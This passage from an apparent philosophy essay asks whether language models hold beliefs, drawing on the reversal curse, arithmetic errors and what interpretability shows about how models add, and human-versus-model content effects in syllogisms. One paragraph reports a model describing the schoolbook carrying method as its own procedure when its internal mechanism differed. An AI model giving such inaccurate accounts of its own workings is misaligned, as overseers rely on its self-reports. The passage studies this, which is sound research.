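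Kahana's test would also work on language models. If GPT-5's successes in the two directions were independent, it would answer in both directions for about 61 per cent of its stored facts (0.829 × 0.74). If it could always answer in the easier direction when it could answer in the harder one, the figure would be 74 per cent. A result near 74 per cent would not prove that each fact has only one entry, since famous facts are probably easier to recall in both directions. To rule out that explanation, researchers would have to compare facts that were equally well known.

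People do have trouble reversing sequences. Berglund and colleagues note that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, and that psychologists have long found lists harder to recall in reverse. Golovneva and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 correctly gave the line after "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" in the US national anthem, but gave the wrong line when asked what came before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". Many people who can sing the anthem would have to go through it from the beginning to find the earlier line.

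Names are also a special case, because people often remember what an actor has done but can't think of his name. A modest gap like GPT-5's may therefore not be inhuman, though Calderon and colleagues didn't give their questions to people. On Stich's similarity account, GPT-5's gap should count for little against its having beliefs. The complete failure of the fine-tuned models should count for much more, because it is hard to imagine a person learning who directed a film and then having no idea who directed it when someone mentions the film. Such a failure may be easier to imagine in a monkey. Berglund and colleagues cite research in which primates often failed to reverse an order they had learned, and few people would conclude from this alone that monkeys have no beliefs.

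### Does the model believe that A is B?

A fine-tuned model can answer questions about Daphne Barrington in new wording, and can often pick her name from a list. If it didn't believe that she directed "A Journey Through Time", it should fail wherever that fact matters. The harshest reading, that the model lacks this belief, would be a local defeat for belief attribution. It is more plausible for a model that learned the description first and then chose at random among four names.

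Another reading is that the model has the belief but can't retrieve it from the film's title. Cherniak treated his character Smith, who knew that matches ignite petrol, in the same way. This reading fits GPT-5, which usually finds the answer if it has time to reason. It is less convincing for the small models, because it implies that they have a single belief that the right cue would retrieve. The description-first models were given the cue that normally worked, but no longer gave the answer when they also saw four names. The evidence for separate entries also counts against this reading.

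The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo offer a different way to describe such cases. They argue that to predict what someone will do, it isn't enough to list the information they have. We also have to say which information is available to them for which purposes. For example, most English speakers can spell "dreamt", but many are stumped when asked for an English word that ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo record this in an access table, which shows what a person can use in each situation. A table for Lin's models might look like this:

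| Situation | Fact learned with the name first (Daphne Barrington) | Fact learned with the description first (Uriah Hawthorne) |
|---|---|---|
| The question gives only the name | Available | Not available |
| The question gives only the description | Not available | Available |
| The question lists four possible answers | Usually available | Not available |
| The training sentence is in the prompt | Available | Available |

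The last row assumes that Lin's models would do as well in context as GPT-3 and Gemini did. The table describes a form of fragmentation, like Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street, except that Lewis's fragments contradicted each other and these models mostly have gaps. The table lets us predict the model's answers without deciding whether it "really" believes the fact. When nearly every row has the same result, "the model believes it" is a good summary, but for Uriah Hawthorne it would be misleading.

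Like a theory of feasible inferences, an access table explains errors only if it follows from a rule that also predicts new errors. The rule that training makes later words available from earlier ones does this quite well, predicting both the original failure and the zeros in Coda-Forno's experiment. It doesn't predict the trouble with lists. To explain that, Lin and colleagues had to add the assumption that models tend to start from names.

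### Recall or inference

"A is B" and "B is A" are true in exactly the same situations, so if we represent beliefs by possible situations, the two sentences express one belief. On this view, a model that believes one sentence already believes the other and has no inference to make. The reversal curse is then a failure of recall rather than logic, and Cherniak's condition that believers make some useful inferences doesn't apply to it.

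Models almost always infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the premise is in their context, so the fine-tuned models probably fail because they don't have the premise available when the question arrives. The problem therefore seems to be access to the fact on either view of belief, even if beliefs are more like sentences and "A is B" and "B is A" are two beliefs. On that view, missing such an easy step between them would otherwise count heavily against a belief.

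As with Paul's trip to Paris, Hoek's conditions allow a model to say who Daphne Barrington is but have no view about who directed "A Journey Through Time". If the model firmly holds that someone else directed the film, it has contradicted itself. The fine-tuned model that always preferred other people's names was probably falling back on a default guess rather than contradicting itself, because it preferred those names whatever the description said.

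The models do best on Cherniak's stricter standard, which applies to beliefs that a reasoner is considering. They rarely fail to reverse a sentence in their context, and their failures concern information in the weights, where Cherniak expects lapses. The comparison with Smith isn't perfect, because his lapse was temporary. A fine-tuned model that can't name the director when given the film will keep failing however often the question is repeated. Whether it succeeds depends on the cue, so it would be misleading to describe the failure as merely a temporary lapse of memory.

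A reasoning model can sometimes move a fact from its weights into its context by writing it down, and from then on the stricter standard should apply. Suppose a model wrote, while working on a question, that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and then said it didn't know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. That would be like Jones having a = b and b = c firmly in mind and not seeing that a = c. It would be much better evidence that the model didn't believe what it had written than any number of failures to recall the fact in the reverse direction.

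## Arithmetic errors, and what is found inside the model when it adds

Someone who gives the wrong change usually has all the facts but makes a mistake in working with them, whereas a model that can't name the director of "A Journey Through Time" has trouble reaching a fact. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (first published in 1981), Stich (2011) describes a neighbourhood boy who sells him lemonade and gives him two cents too little in change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't very good at doing sums in his head yet, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat.

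### The lemonade seller

According to Dennett, when someone's behaviour surprises us, we first suspect that they didn't know something or had an unusual aim, and question their rationality only later. Stich thinks we do this only with mistakes we can't imagine making ourselves.

His other example is an astronaut who sets the controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. Perhaps the on-board computer was down and he miscalculated the setting by hand, so he had a false belief about it. Or perhaps he could see an asteroid through the window and forgot to allow for its gravity. Both explanations combine ordinary beliefs with a failure of reasoning. If we could attribute beliefs only to perfect reasoners, we would have to give up both explanations and could no longer say whether the astronaut was bad at arithmetic or absent-minded.

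Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, replied that there may be no precise belief that fits a mistaken calculation. Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents, Stich pays with a quarter, and the boy hands him a dime and a penny. He owed 13 cents and has given 11. Any of these beliefs would explain the coins:

- 25 − 12 = 11.
- A dime and a penny make 13 cents.
- The lemonade costs 14 cents.
- A quarter is worth 23 cents.

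The boy would probably reject all four if Stich put them to him. But asking is a poor test, because he might then do the sum carefully for the first time, and his answer would show only what he believes now. It is better to watch what change he gives the next few customers. If he always gives 11 cents for a quarter and 38 cents for a half-dollar, he seems to have a false belief about 25 − 12. If he gives 11 and 36, he may have the price wrong. If three customers with quarters get 11, 13 and 12 cents, none of the four beliefs predicts what he does, and Dennett is right that we can't find one that explains the first mistake.

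But Stich doesn't need any of the four. The boy believes that he has received a quarter, that he owes the difference between that and the price, and that these two coins are the right change. Those beliefs explain why he reaches for the coins, stops at two, and would be surprised by a complaint. So even if his mistake leaves no answer to what he believes about 25 − 12, belief attribution fails at most on that point.

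Dennett also objected, in a passage Stich quotes, that fixing a permissible level of error for believers would be like adding a rule to chess that any game with no more than a certain number of illegal moves is legal. This is a good objection to saying, for example, that a model may get one sum in twenty wrong and still have beliefs about numbers. It doesn't apply to a theory that describes how a particular person gets from some beliefs to others, including the steps they get wrong. Dennett considered a theory like this too, but he assumed that a real believer would make fewer of the valid steps than an ideal one. The way some children subtract shows that a believer can also reliably make invalid steps.

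### Children who follow a wrong rule

In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described many common subtraction errors, which they called bugs. A bug is a small fault in a procedure that the child otherwise follows correctly. For example, 671 − 28 is 643, but a child who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top, gets 657. He takes 1 from 8 in the units column and 2 from 7 in the tens column, then copies down the 6. Another child has the same bug and also subtracts 1 whenever there is nothing below a digit, so she writes 5 instead of 6 and gets 557.

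| Sum | Right answer | Child with one bug | Child with both bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 − 32 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 346 − 21 | 325 | 325 | 225 |
| 671 − 28 | 643 | 657 | 557 |

The child with one bug gets half of these right. A teacher who saw only his score might think he was careless, but anyone who knew his rule could predict all four answers.

Researchers built computer programs to find such rules automatically. Brown and Van Lehn report that these programs analysed thousands of students' work and produced an extensive catalogue of precisely defined bugs. They then proposed a theory to predict which bugs would occur in a given skill. It says that a student who gets stuck partway through a procedure improvises a simple way to continue, called a repair. For example, a child who hasn't learned to borrow gets stuck at 1 − 8, and can finish the sum by subtracting 1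 from 8 instead. A defender of bounded believers needs this kind of theory, because it derives errors from an account of the procedure instead of listing them after they occur.

A systematic error can therefore be better evidence of belief than a mixture of right and wrong answers. If a child gives 657, marks a classmate's 643 wrong, and shows her how to do it "properly", the natural explanation is that he has a false belief about how to subtract and reasons correctly from it. The evidence is weaker if he only follows the rule, since people can follow a rule out of habit without having a view about whether it is right. A child who handles 1 − 8 differently on every page may have no belief about how to do it.

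Many children's errors seem to fit no such rule. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, say that the diagnostic programs failed on about half of the children they analysed. These children might have changed rules, slipped at random or had a bug that was missing from the catalogue. We can't tell which from a failed diagnosis, so we can't assume that every wrong sum comes from a definite wrong belief. But nobody would say that the undiagnosed children had no beliefs about numbers.

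### Sums and word problems that models get wrong

Language models tend to do worse on longer sums when they have to answer without writing out steps or using a program. As with the children, the pattern of errors matters more than the score. A model that knows the method but slips at random should get worse gradually as the numbers get longer, as it would on problems with more steps. If the model is nearly perfect up to six digits and almost always wrong at seven, it probably has a method that works only for shorter numbers.

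The length of the numbers is also easily confused with the need to carry. Both 4,444 + 3,333 and 6,789 + 5,678 add four-digit numbers, but only the second requires carrying. A model that never carried would get the first right and answer 11,357 instead of 12,467 for the second. If its wrong answers were regularly short by the missing carries, we could describe its rule as precisely as the child's. We could not do this if its wrong answers were scattered over thousands of numbers.

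Word problems also test whether a model picks the right calculation to do. *GSM-Symbolic*, a test from 2024, rewrote school word problems so that only the names or the numbers changed, and found that models' results changed too. Errors after a name change count more against a model, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a fair test needs numbers about as hard as the old ones. If a model correctly works out how many marbles Sophie has left but gets it wrong when Sophie becomes Priya, its first answer depended on something that has no bearing on the problem.

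Such results are part of a wider dispute, which Millière and Buckner describe. Sceptics think that language models succeed on cases close to their training examples (interpolation) but fail on cases unlike anything they were trained on (extrapolation). Their evidence includes performance that collapses after superficial changes to a task. This is a weak argument against belief, because people also often fail to extrapolate. The child with the subtraction bug learned a method that works on the sums he met first, where the top digit was always larger. He went wrong when he extended it to new sums, but he still believes that 85 − 32 is 53. A failure caused by a change of name is more damaging to the case for belief, because the model is still facing the same kind of problem.

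The 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking* started a similar argument about competence and performance in reasoning models. Critics disputed whether the models failed on long puzzles because they could not reason or because of the test conditions, such as a limit on how much they could write.

These studies are now mostly of historical interest as measures of what models can do. Millière and Buckner (2026) say that leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on benchmarks that include advanced mathematics. Even if some of those problems were in the training text, the arithmetic errors of older models don't show that current models can't do mathematics.

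A model that can run code only has to write a long sum correctly, and the computer adds the numbers. A model that can't run code can still write out the column method. Each column has 100 possible pairs of digits, with or without a carried 1, so there are only 200 cases to know, however long the numbers are. Memorising every sum of two ten-digit numbers would instead require about 10<sup>20</sup> entries. A model that gets a twenty-digit sum wrong when it answers immediately, but right when it writes out the steps, has the knowledge it needs but fails to apply all of it in one go.

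Some mathematicians are bad at mental arithmetic, and their colleagues don't doubt that they understand numbers. A system that solves hard mathematical problems but fails at addition may seem strange because children learn to add first, but on Cherniak's view, the order in which people find things easy has no special importance.

### How small models subtract

The tests so far measure only models' answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four models to find out whether they follow a general procedure, like the column method children learn, or recall memorised answers. They studied two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and two older models, Pythia and GPT-J. Their main example was "226 − 68 =", which the smaller Llama had to complete immediately.

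The researchers first located the parts of the network involved in the calculation. They recorded the model's internal activity on an unrelated sum, such as "21 + 17 =". Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one part with that part's recorded activity. If the probability of the right answer, 158, fell, or the probability of the other sum's answer rose, that part was involved. They found a few components that copy the numbers and the minus sign to the last position in the text, and a series of later layers that produce the answer there. When they kept these parts and replaced the rest of the network's activity with its average, the right answer's score retained, on average, 96 per cent of its usual advantage over its score in a fully averaged network.

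A simple classifier could read the answer from the network's activity with high accuracy only from about halfway through the network's 32 layers, and only at the last position. About 200 units in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5 per cent of the layer, were enough to get the sums right. Nikankin and colleagues then checked which sums activated these units. One unit responded strongly to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made answers in that range more likely. Other units responded to a pattern in just one of the numbers and passed on information that later units could use.

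No single unit works out the answer. Suppose one unit slightly raises the score of every answer from 150 to 180, another does the same for answers that end in 8, and a third for answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets all three increases, so it has the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rough rules, none of which determines the answer alone. They conclude that the models use neither a robust procedure nor memorised sums.

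The researchers classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important units for each operation as heuristics of a recognisable type. The standard was fairly generous, since a unit counted if more than 60 per cent of the relevant sums overlapped. But they also switched off the units for one heuristic at a time and compared the effect on sums that fitted its pattern and sums that didn't. This is better evidence than a match alone that the network uses the heuristics. They found the same mechanism early in training, so it doesn't seem to have replaced a tidier method later on.

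The study used sums that the models got right, with numbers small enough to be single tokens, which in the smaller Llama means up to 1,000. The tokenizer splits longer numbers into pieces, and the network would have to combine partial results across them. The models also had to answer without writing out steps, so the findings leave open what a much stronger model does when it can write them out.

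A representationalist might count the answer that can be read from the network's internal state as a belief that 226 − 68 is 158. It is usually correct, since the researchers used only sums the model gets right, and it affects the output. But it appears just before the network writes "158", so it might only be preparation for writing that number. To show that it is belief-like in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, researchers would have to show that it also fits the model's other states, for example that the same network treats 158 + 68 as 226.

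### 36 + 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that a version of Claude adds 36 and 59 using separate pathways, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. The two results together are enough to determine the answer, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in a given digit. Here the last digit must be 5, since 6 + 9 is 15, and if the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 fits.

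This method should also lead to its own kind of mistake. An estimate that was too high, between 98 and 107, would give 105, and one that was too low would give 85. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so that answer alone wouldn't distinguish the two methods. But forgetting to carry never makes a sum too large, so answers that are too large by exactly ten would suggest a bad estimate. An answer such as 94 would suggest a fault in the pathway for the last digit. An account of mechanism is most useful when it makes predictions like these, because testing them could show that the account is wrong.

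When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. This could be a false belief about its own workings, or no belief at all, since explanations of addition in its training text would nearly always describe that method. A person who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 might also explain it by counting up in eights. Whether or not the model holds a false belief, its mistaken explanation is a reason to doubt what it says about its method, but not its answer of 95. Explaining the method afterwards also differs from writing out the columns before answering, because in that case the model can use the written digits to reach its result.

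### What a wrong sum defeats

Suppose a model gets 36 + 59 right in this way but gets the sum of two twelve-digit numbers wrong. We could conclude that it doesn't believe 36 + 59 is 95, that it doesn't understand addition, or that it has the belief and understands addition but reached a limit.

On Dennett's account, an unusual mechanism can't by itself rule out a belief. Stich discusses two robots that Dennett imagined, both designed to behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes are closely modelled on Mary's, while Sally produces the same outputs by a different computational strategy. Dennett says we can attribute all of Mary's beliefs to both robots, because the attributions predict what all three will do. He allows that Sally's delays and errors may differ from Mary's, and those differences are what is at issue for a language model. When the sums are short, the model is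 like Sally, and attributing to it the belief that 36 + 59 is 95 predicts its answers as well as it predicts Mary's.

Stich thinks that what happens inside a system does matter, because he takes beliefs to be states that cause behaviour. He argues from Dennett's own concession that we would be unsettled to discover that some people were puppets controlled by Martians, although we could still predict their behaviour just as well. Stich concludes that our ordinary concept of belief is about more than prediction. But his view doesn't require any particular way of adding. Someone trained on an abacus may add by picturing beads, and nobody would say that she doesn't believe her answers. A puppet is different because its behaviour is worked out somewhere else, whereas a bag of heuristics is inside the model.

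On Stich's account, we are reluctant to say that someone believes a claim if they would infer very different things from it than we would. Someone who believes that 36 + 59 is 95 should also say that 59 + 36 is 95, that 95 − 59 is 36, and that £90 won't pay for two items at £36 and £59. If a model did all of this, there would be little reason to deny it the belief. There is some reason to check subtraction in particular, because in the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, about 45 per cent of the important units for each operation were unique to that operation. Addition and subtraction may therefore be less closely connected in such a model than in a child who learned each as the reverse of the other. Ordinary training seems to leave a similar gap between the two directions of a fact, "A is B" and "B is A".

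Whether the model understands addition depends on what understanding requires. If it requires a general procedure that the network carries out in one go, Nikankin's models don't understand addition. But that standard is harsh, because most adults can't add two twelve-digit numbers in their heads. If it requires knowing how to add any two numbers given enough time and paper, we have to test the model by letting it write out the columns. A model that then gets long sums right has the general method, even though it doesn't use it for short ones. A model that still fails, and doesn't improve when the columns are simple, has probably learned some sums without learning what addition is, so we should attribute beliefs to it only about those sums.

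Two cases from Stich show why the twelve-digit error is weak evidence. Oscar, a safety engineer, failed to stop an operation that led to an explosion. His data entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger, but nobody could have known that the equation followed until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Oscar believed his data and isn't to blame for missing the consequence. Otto, a junior employee, had memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashed. The light flashed and he did nothing. If he says he remembered the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to act, we suspect that he is hiding something or didn't really know the instruction.

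A model that has to produce a twelve-digit sum at once is closer to Oscar's position, because the answer follows from what it has but it can't work it out in the time allowed. A model in Otto's position would write out 6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1, write 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, and then report a total of 85, even though everything it needed was in the text in front of it. If that happened regularly, rather than once in a long run of correct answers, it would be hard to maintain that the model believed the steps it had written.

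## The same logic problems given to people and to models

An arithmetic test compares a model's answers with the right ones, but researchers can also give the same logic problem to people and to models to see whether they make the same mistakes. On Stich's similarity account, an error we share with a system shouldn't count against its having beliefs, and might even be a reason to think it has them.

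### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these two examples of syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises:

- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

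The argument about whales is valid, because its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. The argument about roses is invalid, although every sentence in it is true. The same form of argument would show that mice are insects, since all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen.

People often get such arguments wrong because they judge them partly by whether they believe the conclusion, which is called a content effect. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted about 90 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

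The habit behind the mistake is usually a good one. A valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion, so anyone who hears an argument that whales walk should suspect a flaw. People make mistakes in the experiment because they have to assume the premises are true and judge only whether the conclusion follows.

### A matched comparison

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested five models: Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. All of them date from 2022 or 2023, so the results are now history as a measure of what models can do. The team also recruited 625 people in the United Kingdom, and later another 360, whom it offered a bonus for solving the hardest problem. Each person answered one question from each of three tasks:

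- **Comparisons.** Complete "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are..." with "smaller than seas" or "bigger than seas". In another version, the premise was that puddles are bigger than seas.
- **Syllogisms.** Say whether an argument is valid. The arguments came in sets of four about the same things, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, so that each set had a valid and an invalid argument for a believable conclusion and for an unbelievable one.
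- **Wason's selection task.** Choose exactly two of the four cards to test a rule. Some rules were realistic, such as that passengers leaving the US must have shown a passport. Others were arbitrary, such as that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. There are six ways to choose two cards from four, so a guess is right one time in six.

People and models did well on the comparisons, and the content made no statistically significant difference. On the syllogisms, people and all five models did better when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. The published paper shows accuracy in graphs, but it is possible to work out figures for three of the models from the statistical tables in the team's preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022):

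| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent in both columns, and a model that looked only at whether the conclusion was believable would score 100 and 0. PaLM 2-M came closer to judging whether conclusions were believable than to judging whether arguments were valid.

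The selection task was hard for everyone. The team estimated that people who took more than 80 seconds were right about 38 per cent of the time with realistic rules and 16 per cent with arbitrary ones. Faster people were right about 12 and 8 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The larger models generally did better than people, and they also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. Asking a strong model to write out its reasoning raised its accuracy on arbitrary rules, much as taking longer seemed to help people.

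The similarity between people and models on syllogisms extended to individual problems. When people were ten percentage points more accurate on one syllogism than on another, models were on average about five points more accurate on it, after controlling for validity and believability. Models were also less confident about problems that people took longer to answer, with confidence measured as the gap between the probabilities of a model's two most likely answers.

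On the selection task, people and models made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards that the rule mentions, as many of Wason's subjects had. The models did this less often and were more likely to choose a card that couldn't break the rule whatever was on its back. There was also no significant relationship between which rules were hard for people and which were hard for models.

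### Mistakes that belief can't explain

*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) used syllogisms whose terms had no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that nobody would have a view about the conclusion. It compared four sizes of PaLM 2 with 139 people from an earlier study, who had each answered 64 types of syllogism by choosing from eight conclusions and "nothing follows".

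On the 27 types that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about three-quarters of the time. The types that PaLM 2 did badly on were ones that people also did badly on, though the larger models solved several that most people got wrong. For example, given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, which only 3 per cent of people gave. The PaLM 2 models were also confidently wrong about this type. Larger models were somewhat more prone to such errors than smaller ones.

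The other 37 types have no valid conclusion, so the right answer is "nothing follows". People are reluctant to give this answer, but the models almost never gave it, so they scored close to zero. Eisape and colleagues found that asking the question another way could elicit the answer, so the format explains at least part of this failure.

They also tested Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. Its overall accuracy was similar to people's, but it struggled with some problems that people find easy, such as working out what follows from "some A are B" and "all B are C". People and models can therefore reason quite differently even when their average accuracy is similar.

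Averages over people hide just as much. Suppose that half of a group always judge arguments by their conclusions and the other half reason perfectly. The group will get 50 per cent of the conflicting syllogisms right, and a model that guesses on every one will get about 50 per cent too, although nobody in the group resembles that model. Lampinen and colleagues asked each person only one question of each kind, which stopped people from learning from earlier questions but also hid each person's pattern of answers. Eisape and colleagues pooled the answers of people who had each answered all 64 types of syllogism. Comparing each model with each person would be more informative, because we attribute beliefs to individuals rather than samples.

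### Instructions, scoring and familiar questions

People and models can't take quite the same test. In the selection task, people clicked on cards and could look again before continuing, while a model had to give both cards in one answer. The wording of the instructions may also matter. Poddar and colleagues told models to reply "correct" if the conclusion followed and "incorrect" if it didn't, but a hasty reader could take "correct" to mean "true", which would look just like a content effect.

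The models' scores also depend on how their answers are chosen. Lampinen and colleagues took the answer whose probability the question had raised the most, rather than the most probable answer, to correct for a model's general preference for some phrases. When they used the raw probabilities instead, several models called every syllogism valid, while the larger PaLM 2 scored over 75 per cent on every kind of selection rule, including the arbitrary ones. The models' errors on the selection task also looked more human in some cases. Among models that did vary their answers, the content effect mostly remained, so it is a more robust finding than any particular score or the difference in errors between people and models.

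A model may also have seen the problem in its training data. Wason's card problem and its drinking-age version appear in many articles and textbooks, usually with the solution. Lampinen and colleagues therefore wrote new problems, which rules out the simplest kind of memorisation.

### Newer models and attempts to remove the bias

Some models with reasoning training show almost none of the bias. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 per cent right when belief and logic agreed and 98.6 per cent when they conflicted. They adapted the problems from published psychology experiments, so some might have been in the models' training data. But they also replaced the ordinary words with invented ones, such as "blargs" and "zimons", and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict on both versions almost 99 per cent of the time, which is hard to explain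 by memory.

Qwen3-Next Thinking, another model with reasoning training, seems to be an exception. It scored 86 per cent when belief and logic agreed and 58 per cent when they conflicted, but the gap probably has nothing to do with belief. The test counted conclusions in invented words as unbelievable, so it classed 58 of its 76 valid arguments as conflicts between belief and logic. Qwen accepted only 43 per cent of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. A model that accepted arguments at those rates and completely ignored believability would score about 87 and 57 per cent, so Qwen's reluctance to call arguments valid is enough to explain the apparent bias.

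Asking an ordinary model to reason in steps doesn't always help. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models told to ignore plausibility and think step by step often wrote out reasoning that still ended in the believable answer. One model's steps relied on the fact that birds aren't cows, which had no bearing on whether the conclusion followed.

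Other researchers have tried to remove the bias directly with activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a network while it is running to push its processing in a chosen direction. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) found that this reduced the content effect and made the models' judgements of validity more accurate.

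In 2026, SemEval, a series of competitions for language software, included a task that scored systems on both accuracy and the size of their content effect. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that rewriting each argument as its bare structure substantially reduced the effect. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduced it in small models by training them on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found a large content effect in a small model, Qwen 3 4B, and got better results by having the model translate arguments into formulas for a separate logic program to check. The paper also warns that the competition's measure is so sensitive, and its sample so small, that it can heavily penalise accurate systems with little bias.

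These remedies support different conclusions about what the model can do. When a logic program gives the verdict, success shows that the model can translate arguments, but not that it can judge them. When steering works, the model itself gives the better answer, so it probably had some ability to judge validity that its other processing obscured. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) supports this explanation by citing earlier research, which found that components carrying information about believability could interfere with a set of components that handled syllogisms. The content effect would then be a performance error, though one that arises inside the model, like the memorised answers that lowered the scores of Nanda's small network.

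### What a shared error shows

As with Wason's students, a mistake that most people make can't show that a model has no beliefs, but this doesn't yet give us a reason to think it has any.

A content effect seems to give us a reason to attribute a belief, because the usual explanation of the human mistake is that people accept the argument about roses more readily than the argument about mice because they believe that roses are flowers and don't believe that mice are insects. The two arguments have the same form, so someone with no view about roses or mice would have no reason to treat them differently. A model that treats them differently is using information about roses in a task that doesn't call for it. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false baking temperature, and the model then used that temperature in code for an oven.

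A sceptic will reply that the model learned from text by people who accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe, and that it is only copying this pattern, without believing anything.

The crudest form of this reply is that the model stores what people have written and looks up the answer. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, which holds a conversation by searching a list of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some passages word for word, but that they can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that is not in their training data. The models in the matched comparison showed the bias on problems the researchers had just written.

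It is more plausible that the models copied a habit. Lampinen and colleagues consider this, and note that people may also pick up reasoning habits from one another. They also suggest that people and models could develop the same bias separately because it is useful to both. Most conclusions people encounter are believable, and so is most of the text a model has to predict. The experiments can't show which explanation is right.

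Even if the models copied the habit, they must have some way to tell which new conclusions are believable. They needn't believe those conclusions themselves. A screenwriter can write a character who falls for bad arguments that the Earth is flat without agreeing, but has to know what the character believes. If a model is like this, its mistake about roses suggests that it has beliefs about what people believe, though it doesn't show that the model itself believes roses are flowers. So this form of the reply supports at most a local defeat.

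A more damaging reply is that the model responds only to how familiar a sentence is. People say "roses are flowers" more often than "mice are insects", and a program could use that difference without any beliefs about roses, mice or people.

On the similarity account, if making the mistakes people make supports attributing beliefs to a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have lost some of that support by reasoning better. Stich could answer that we can easily imagine judging these arguments correctly, as a careful logician does, so Gemini is still like us in the relevant way. But if avoiding the mistake is just as consistent with having beliefs as making it, then making it is not much evidence of belief.

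### Results that would separate copying from belief

New problems rule out memorised answers, but a model could still be copying a human habit or responding to familiar wording. To distinguish these from belief, researchers need cases where what the model takes to be true differs from what people believe or from what sounds familiar.

Common misconceptions can help show whether a model's bias follows familiarity or what the model takes to be true. The claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains is very familiar, but a model may reliably label it false. If the model still accepts a bad argument for this claim more readily than one for an equally false but unfamiliar claim, its bias follows familiarity. If it treats the two alike, and accepts bad arguments more readily when it takes the conclusion to be true, its bias follows what it takes to be true.

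Researchers could also implant a false claim by training a model to say that cakes bake at 450°F. If the model's bias follows its own beliefs, it should be too generous to bad arguments for 450°F. If it has copied a bias towards what people believe, it should favour those for 350°F. The training documents would also make "450°F" sound familiar, so the best test would use a consequence that none of them states, such as that an oven that can't go above 400°F is unsuitable for sponge cakes. Familiar wording alone would not easily explain a bias towards that conclusion.

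When people and models find the same problems difficult, this is weaker evidence that their minds are similar than it seems. A model can't simply have copied the link between its confidence and people's response times, because text rarely records how long people hesitated over a problem. But some problems may be harder for any reasoner, perhaps because they are longer or leave more possibilities to consider. Similar difficulty would then reflect the problems rather than similar minds. It would be better evidence if people and models made the same odd mistake on an easy problem, though a model might have copied that too.

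The selection task results are evidence against the simplest idea of copying, that models imitate what most people do. A model that did this would pick the two cards the rule mentions, but the models picked them less often than people did. The models may instead have learned from explanations of the task, which usually give the right answer, but this doesn't explain their tendency to choose irrelevant cards.

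Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing the training data to find out what causes the bias. For example, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with the fallacious arguments removed. If both models showed the bias equally, they could not have got it by copying people's fallacies. Nobody could find every bad argument in billions of pages, but the experiment might be manageable with a small model and a smaller collection of text.

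All of these tests work only on a model that still has the bias. To use them on a system like Gemini 2.5 Pro, researchers would have to find harder arguments or stop it from reasoning before it answers, and would then be studying it under conditions in which people seldom use it.

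## Tests of whether a model's probabilities, answers and choices agree

Researchers can't yet check whether a model's forecast about next year is correct, but they can check whether its statements about the forecast event are consistent. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 to the claim that a certain bridge will open next year and, in another conversation, 0.45 to the claim that it won't. Exactly one of these claims is true, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.15.

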